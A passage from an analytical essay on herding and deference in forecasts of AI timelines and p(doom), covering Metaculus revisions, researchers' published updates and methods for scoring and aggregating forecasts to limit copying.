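| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

These dates are too few and too unevenly spaced for a proper test of trending revisions, but they don't look like gradual movement in one direction. The weaker date changed less. Metaculus forecasters pushed it back by about nine months over nearly two years, from December 2026 at the end of 2024 to September 2027 by the second half of 2026.

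Small changes in who takes part can move these figures. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the general date fell by 21 months, while the number of forecasters on the question rose from 1,437 to 1,499. If the 62 newcomers were also the last 62 people to forecast, they had about 56% of the total weight under Metaculus's formula. They could have caused most of the fall even if nobody else changed their mind. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, recorded that the date had risen to September 2032. That rise could have a similar cause.

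Members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Kokotajlo, changed direction at about the same times, moving their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Since January, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

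Kokotajlo and colleagues' main reason was news that anyone could check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks can get before a model fails half of them, with length counted in the hours a human expert would need. Newer models had kept up a fast trend on this measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner, because if nobody at the companies had believed in early dates, that would have been evidence against those dates.

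By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They work together and use the same model, yet the gap between their medians was two years or slightly more in January, April and August. Their medians moved together but did not converge, which suggests they were responding to the same evidence and not to each other's dates.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one case of deliberate deference in enough detail to measure it. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that human engineers would become unnecessary when AI made coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain was doubling every 3.6 months, which would bring it to 19 by late November 2027. Kokotajlo instead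 used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower, and this gave May 2028. Other people's opinions therefore moved this estimate by up to six months. Because Kokotajlo published the reason for the adjustment, a reader can recalculate the date without it, which is impossible with a forecast on Metaculus.

The group's estimates kept moving the same way in 2026, which is one sign of slow updating. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Their forecast dates also moved earlier in both April and August. But two moves would go in the same direction half the time by chance, and the estimates aren't independent of one another.

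### Nearly everyone expected too little

If forecasters copied one another, they might all be wrong in the same direction, and over the past two years many of them were. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026.

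Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and made the same mistake. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematical problem by the end of 2027. His forecast most likely to prove too high was $225 billion for the annual revenue of leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

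Todd doesn't mention anyone else's numbers when he explains his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

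Cotra reasoned similarly and also ended up too low. In January 2026 the best model could do software tasks that take a person about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Then METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for a model released less than three months after the previous leader, though this estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by early March her forecast already felt much too conservative. Anyone who looked at the same graph and hedged between the same two trend lines would have made much the same error, whether or not they had seen her forecast.

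The forecasts also differed too much for everyone to have been repeating one number. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median respondent expected the best AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's respondents were also close on most of the other tests, although they underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. So "almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong, at least for 2025.

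More deference would have helped in this case, because the forecasters moved too little towards a well-known number. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Many people dismissed those promises as hype. It was hard to know in advance how far to trust the companies, since they had better information but also an obvious reason to exaggerate.

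### Eight days in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all six of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the one of the six with the earliest dates, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

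Shared news explains this move well. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single source of evidence, and it contradicted a forecast they had on record. By their reading, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. A big, immediate revision is the right response to evidence that seemed that unlikely.

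The revision made six forecasts depend heavily on one report. If METR overestimated how much of the acceleration came from AI, all six are wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also used several other methods, with median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these relied on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or what staff said about their own productivity, so they add less support than the same number of independent methods would.

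On 13 November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

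Patel's announcement came three days after the AI Futures Project's post, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay, so it could look like copying. But Patel says his views had been changing for three months, so the change began before METR's assessment. He also gives reasons that others can check. AI was unreliable at adding four-digit numbers in 2023 and had since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February.

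Patel's essay may be a better example of learning from other people's arguments. He had debated the subject with guests and friends during those months and probably got some of his evidence from them. If so, his new view isn't independent of theirs, but he gives reasons for it as well as a date. A listener who moves to 2030 because both Patel and Kokotajlo expect AI to automate research soon should remember that the two rely on some of the same evidence.

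Two weeks later, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, on Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040. Seeing the same news and knowing each other's numbers had not been enough to make their forecasts match.

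### Why p(doom) is different

Outcomes can't correct a p(doom) that has spread by copying. Someone who copies an inflation forecast finds out within a year or two whether it was right. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and a forecast that humanity will survive until 2100 can't be confirmed before then.

There is some evidence that people respond to prominent people's p(doom) as well as to their arguments. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Two months later, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated how far to defer to him. One participant noted that the post had caused a strong reaction despite containing hardly any new arguments, and doubted that it would have had nearly as much effect if someone less famous had written it.

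Another participant thought that most effective altruists should defer to Yudkowsky more, at least about which ideas to take seriously. Part of the evidence was that the movement had come much closer to his views over the previous decade. The strength of that evidence depends on why people moved. If they were convinced by his arguments after weighing them, their agreement supports him. If they moved because they already deferred to him, their agreement shows only that he was influential, and using it as a reason for more deference is circular.

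A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders collected both timelines and p(doom) from the same people, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on the largest risks. Their median date for an even chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, or about five to ten years away. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half ran from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%, a 361-fold difference in odds.

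The agreement about dates bothered one commenter, who described an echo chamber in which the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos by some of the most central people, poll them, and then report that leaders agree. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

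The dates could be close together even if nobody had read any memos, because people who expect AGI in a hundred years seldom make a career of preparing for it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than the summit's, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the summit's narrow range owes much to who was there. Forecasters who agree on a median may also be very unsure of it. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

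People can give widely different p(doom) figures without having thought about the risk independently. If 50 people copy someone who says 90% and another 50 copy someone who says 1%, the group's figures are far apart but reflect only two opinions. The summit's answers have a main peak between 20% and 29% and a second, smaller group above 50%, which could reflect two such camps or two honest readings of the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, notes that online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling one another "doomers" or "accelerationists". Where that happens, people might copy their own side and exaggerate their distance from the other, so herding and anti-herding would occur together.

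Some of the spread comes from people estimating different things rather than disagreeing. One AI safety researcher who commented on the summit survey gave a 35% chance to AI taking over within ten years. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. The same beliefs could therefore give a p(doom) of 35% for takeover or about 9% for extinction. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but that leaves out later extinction and disempowerment. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey, warned that most such estimates aren't directly comparable, because some stop at 2070, some count only extinction and some cover only one kind of scenario.

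People can copy a number without its definition. If someone hears that a well-known researcher's p(doom) is 35% and adopts it as the chance that everyone will die, their number is almost four times the researcher's own estimate of that outcome.

### What data would settle it

Public statements show when people announced a view, but rarely when they formed it or whose numbers they had seen. The movement test on Metaculus's AI questions couldn't show this either. The most useful data would come from asking the same few hundred people every month for their probability of AGI by a fixed year, and which forecasts they had read since the last time.

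It would also help to ask separately for people's independent impressions. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and not to defer to others. If interviewers asked every year for both the independent impression and the person's overall view, they could see which one changed after a prominent person changed their mind. This would detect deliberate deference better than anchoring, because people often can't tell where their beliefs came from, as the survey respondent with the secondhand timelines found.

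Some revisions would be natural experiments for detecting deference. Suppose Kokotajlo found a mistake in his spreadsheet and moved his forecast by two years, in a week with no AI news. People who deferred to him would have good reason to move their forecasts too, but people who said they relied on their own judgment would not, unless they had used his calculation. If people in the second group moved without having used it, they had been deferring to him without saying so or without knowing it.

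An experiment could answer the question more directly. At the next summit, the organisers could show a random half of the attendees last year's median p(doom) before asking for theirs. But 59 people would be far too few. The standard deviation of the answers in 2026 was 24 points, so the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more between the halves. If the median shown was 15 points from what people would otherwise have said, and they moved a third of the way towards it, the difference would be 5 points, and detecting it would take about 370 people in each group. The organisers would need far fewer people if they first asked everyone for a blind forecast and then compared how much each group revised, because most of the variation between people would no longer affect the comparison.

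## What can reduce copying without throwing information away?

The forecaster whose own estimate is 35% and who sees a community prediction of 20% does best to enter about 21.5%, but later visitors can learn almost nothing from that about what she knew. Da and Huang found the same conflict between individual and group accuracy on Estimize. Telling people to ignore a good crowd isn't much of a solution, because their own forecasts would be less accurate for other people's benefit. Most remedies are meant to recover the 35% as well as the 21.5%, and each has a drawback.

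### Asking before showing

A site can record each person's forecast before showing the crowd's number, then let the person revise. It can average the blind forecasts, while each forecaster uses her revised one for her own decisions. Estimize adopted a version of this in 2015. Metaculus does something similar for the first people on a question by hiding the crowd's number, usually for two or three days but for weeks on some tournament questions.

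Blind forecasts go out of date. If news arrives a month later, a forecaster who has already seen the community forecast can't make another truly blind one. A site could keep the community forecast hidden from a random tenth of its visitors so some new forecasts stay blind, but those visitors would forecast less accurately.

Blind forecasting also doesn't correct errors that people share before they see one another's answers. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups whose first answers had a larger shared bias later made larger errors. Members of these groups also then gave more weight to one another's answers, perhaps because they took their agreement as confirmation.

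Keeping first forecasts on record can also make people reluctant to revise them. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models two experts who each make a forecast, get new evidence and forecast again, knowing that an employer will judge their ability from the whole record. More able experts follow new evidence when it contradicts their first forecast. A less able expert may repeat her first forecast if she thinks it will turn out to be right, and she is more tempted to do this if she hears that a colleague agreed with her.

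The best policy in the model is to tell the forecaster about some of the cases where her colleague agrees with her, and to hide every disagreement until she has revised. If she hears nothing, she then has just enough reason to suspect a disagreement that she reports the new evidence. The benefit is small. In one worked case, the policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than always showing the colleague's forecast. It can also do worse than complete secrecy, such as when missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Like other reputational motives, this one should matter little for anonymous forecasters.

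### Saying whose number it is

People can't hide the crowd's forecast in an ordinary conversation, but they can say where their own came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from October 2022, says that most people's timelines probably come from the same ten or so people, while listeners treat each one as a separate opinion. It suggests saying, for example, that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to defer to.

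One commenter traced such a chain. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach some milestone, because many smart people they trusted said so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or so opinions may have been mostly one opinion, repeated. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so the people who deferred to him had a good forecast, but they may have mistakenly counted it as a dozen independent ones.

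If people also say how much weight they gave someone, a listener can undo the deference. Suppose a person said in late 2022 that their date was 2034, and that a third of the weight was on Cotra's 2040. Their own date must have been

(2034 − 1/3 × 2040) / (2/3) = 2031.

In practice, few people know how much weight they give each source. Another commenter warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when they only trusted the speaker. The arguments people hear are also selective, since a speaker may not mention the counterarguments. Even if someone tries to keep an independent impression separate from their overall view, the two may merge over time. Naming sources still takes little effort, and it helps even when the weights are rough. It would work better if people didn't lose status by admitting that they had no view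 of their own.

### Should people have their own AI timelines?

In a March 2026 LessWrong post, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, the writer asked whether forming a view was worth the effort. They had doubted that they could improve on Kokotajlo's or Cotra's forecasts, and had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that person's forecast.

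There are good reasons to defer. Nobody has time to work out every important question, and experts have information that an outsider can't reproduce by thinking hard. Averages of forecasts have often beaten clever people who thought they could do better. People who know little about a subject are also bad at judging their own reasoning about it. The post adds that reasoning from first principles alone often fails worse than deference, and that nobody really proposes ignoring every existing forecast.

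One argument against deferring to experts on AI is that they disagree, so a person still has to choose whom to follow. Metaculus, Yudkowsky and a typical professor of machine learning would give different answers. Preferring people with good forecasting records to company leaders with inside information is already a judgment about the subject. Someone who has only copied a date also can't tell how to change it when news arrives. A survey or community prediction is useful to copy only if enough of its participants haven't copied others. The writer recommends "mindful deferring", which means learning enough about the arguments to understand why the experts believe what they do.

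Defenders of deference sometimes compare it to buying index funds, which works as long as other investors still study individual companies. If too many people copy, the crowd becomes less accurate and copying becomes less attractive. This corrects the problem too late in Curty and Marsili's model, where copying stops spreading only when the crowd is about as accurate as one researcher.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating what to believe and what to say as the same question. Someone choosing a career should use the most accurate forecast they can get, including what they learn by deferring to others, but someone answering a survey usually helps more by giving their own view, even if it is less accurate, or by leaving the question blank if they don't have one. Some people who forecast AI already state numbers close to their own view for this reason. Those numbers may still not be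 independent, because a community also influences which arguments its members hear and take seriously.

### Scores that pay nothing for copying

Someone who always copies the community prediction gets a high Baseline score, as Metaculus conceded in 2023 when a LessWrong user raised the problem. Subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's would fix this. Metaculus had done this with its Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of all the others, so an exact copy earned zero.

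Metaculus started replacing the Relative score in late 2023. Most people had negative scores because the community prediction is hard to beat, and Metaculus says this demoralised many of them and discouraged them from entering tournaments. The newer Peer score compares each forecaster with the average score of the others. The *Scores FAQ* explains that the community prediction has a positive Peer score because a median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts in it. Someone who copies the community prediction will therefore usually earn a positive score too.

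Even the Relative score gave people no reason to reveal their independent impressions. Suppose the right probability is 21.5%, and a forecaster's score is 100 × log(p/c), where p is the probability she gave to the actual outcome and c is the probability the crowd gave to it.

| Forecast | Average score against a crowd at 20% |
|---|---|
| 20%, copying the crowd | 0 |
| 21.5%, the best combination | +0.07 |
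| 35%, her own estimate | −4.3 |

She can't change the crowd's score, so her best forecast is still 21.5% after it is subtracted from hers. The subtraction removes the reward for people who have nothing to add, which should keep pure copies out of the median, but a reward of 0.07 points still won't justify a week of research.

Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecast a person has in place when the community prediction appears. These reward people for their own judgment, because they can't yet see a number to copy. But a spot score gives them no reason to update afterwards, and Metaculus wants forecasts that stay current. Metaculus has also considered accuracy measures that leave out forecasts within a set distance of the community prediction. This would exclude people who honestly agree with the crowd, and copiers could get around it by entering a number just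 outside the limit.

Any score that compares people with one another also makes them compete for rank. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this gives people a reason to keep good evidence to themselves. People near the bottom may stop forecasting, even though the crowd could still learn from them.

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, proposes paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's average instead. Suppose five people forecast how many heads will come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. All five have seen the same ten flips, five of which were heads. One has also seen ten flips that the others haven't, six of which were heads. She has seen 11 heads in 20 flips, so her honest forecast is 55. The other four say 50, so the average is 51. If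 she is paid for the average's accuracy, she should say 75, which raises the average to 55.

In Peker's experiments with such coins, people who had private flips exaggerated, on average, in the direction of those flips. A prize for the single best forecast, which can also encourage exaggeration, had no significant effect in small groups. But her forecast of 75 would mislead anyone who read it by itself, and she had to know how many others there were and what they had seen to choose it. In a group of 30, she would have to forecast 200 heads in 100 flips, which is impossible.

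### Counting shared information once

A site can also leave the incentives alone and correct the average. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that each forecast mixes shared and private information, so an average can't give more weight to one without giving more to the other. This does little harm when nearly all the information is shared, as it was among people who had all looked at the same ox, but more when people know different things.

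Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, ask each person for two forecasts, one based on everything she knows and one based only on what she thinks everyone knows. Suppose three people start from even odds, and public news takes the odds of an event to 1 to 4, or 20%. Each also has private evidence that doubles the odds, so each forecasts 2 to 4, or 33%, and their average is also 33%. Multiplying the three odds together would be right if they shared nothing, but here it counts the public news three times and gives 1 to 8, or 11%. Dividing each person's odds by the public odds leaves only the private evidence, which is a doubling from each person. Applying all three doublings to the public odds gives the right answer, 8 to 4, or 67%, which is twice as high as any of the three forecasts.

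Chen and colleagues tested this on groups of nine to eleven Stanford students, who used private or public draws to work out which of ten possible states was the true one. The table shows how far the group's forecast was from one that used every draw correctly. Lower scores are better, and a score of 100 means the forecast was no better than treating all ten states as equally likely.

| Draws each person saw | No correction | Using students' reports of public information | Using the true public information |
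|---|---|---|---|
| 2 private, 2 public | 157 | 62 | 21 |
| 2 private, 2 public (repeat) | 205 | 56 | 18 |
| 3 private, 1 public | 152 | 43 | 22 |
| 3 private, 1 public for half the group | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| 3 private, 1 of 2 different public draws | 58 | 66 | 31 |

In three experiments, counting the public draws repeatedly made the forecast worse than one based on no information. Correcting it with the students' reports removed much of this error in those three, but made the forecast slightly worse in the last experiment. These corrections used a more general formula, which allows for people having seen different public information and doesn't add that information back at the end. The students were weakest at identifying what everyone knew. Chen and colleagues paid them for matching someone else's report, and people can match perfectly by all giving the same uninformative answer.

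Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask an easier second question: what will other people's average forecast be? They call their method pivoting. Suppose shared evidence suggests 20%, while each person also has a private clue that is equally informative. The clues vary from person to person but average 40%, the true value. In a large crowd, the average forecast is halfway between, at 30%. Each person expects other people's clues to be near her own best estimate, so on average they guess that the others will say

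0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%.

The average forecast is higher than the average guess because people's private clues point upwards. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once:

30% + (30% − 25%) = 35%.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, takes the gap between the average forecast and the average guess and adds it twice to the average forecast, which gives exactly 40% here. But if each private clue were four times as informative as the shared evidence, the average forecast would be 36% and the average guess 32.8%. Adding the gap once would then give 39.2%, and adding it twice would overshoot to 42.4%.

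Rilling tested both versions on twelve datasets. Both beat the plain average on all twelve, and adding the gap twice was the best of the methods tested on eight. The gains were large on some trivia questions but small on basketball games, the only real forecasting task. On games in the last 16 of a tournament, the typical error fell from 0.436 to 0.423. The multiplier that would have worked best was above two in nine datasets, including six where it was above five, so no single multiplier suits every crowd.

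In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot also helped most when the chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%, so it may help less on questions about rare disasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, notes that these methods depend on assumptions about what forecasters believe, and that more recent versions have improved results only mildly. The methods face a further problem on Metaculus, where a visitor asked to guess the average forecast can read the community prediction off the page.

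### Correcting a sticky forecast yourself

Someone who only reads a community prediction can't change how the site collects forecasts, but she can try to correct the result. Rearranging the partial-adjustment formula, where w is the weight on the old average, gives the probability that the evidence supports:

E = (new average − w × old average) / (1 − w).

If the community prediction has gone from 10% to 18% and w, the weight on the old forecast, is 0.6, the evidence supports (18 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 30%. A reader who knows w can forecast 30% weeks before the crowd reaches it. But if she assumes 0.6 and w is really 0, the crowd has already responded fully, 18% is the right answer, and her forecast is off by 12 points.

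| Weight on the old average (w) | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 1/3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

A reader who thinks that w is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 should forecast 24%, halfway between the two answers. She should also allow for noise, because when w is 0.6 the formula turns an accidental one-point rise in the new average into a 2.5-point rise. If the crowd is counting the same news twice instead of updating slowly, the correction goes in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where double counting took the crowd from a correct 25% to 50%, the formula with w = 0.6 would give 87.5%.

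Estimating w from past data is hard. Economists often find that revisions predict forecast errors, but Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that these patterns mostly would not have helped someone improve later forecasts using only the data available at the time. There were exceptions, such as a steady bias in forecasts of interest rates.

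One reason may be that the patterns change. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* found that the relationship between revisions and later errors changed over time in American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. If w differs between decades among professional economists, a value estimated from their surveys is a poor guide for Metaculus users forecasting AI.

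A site could measure w by hiding the community prediction from a random group of visitors. Suppose the page shows 10% when news arrives. Visitors who can't see the number enter 30% on average, and those who can see it enter 18%. Seeing the number moved the average 12 of the 20 points towards 10%, so w is 12/20 = 0.6. Readers wouldn't need to correct the forecast on that question, because they could use the blind average. But an estimate of w from many such questions could help them correct other forecasts on the same site, provided it improved forecasts on questions that weren't used to make the estimate. Without a measured w, a reader who corrects 18% to 30% is guessing how much the crowd copied.
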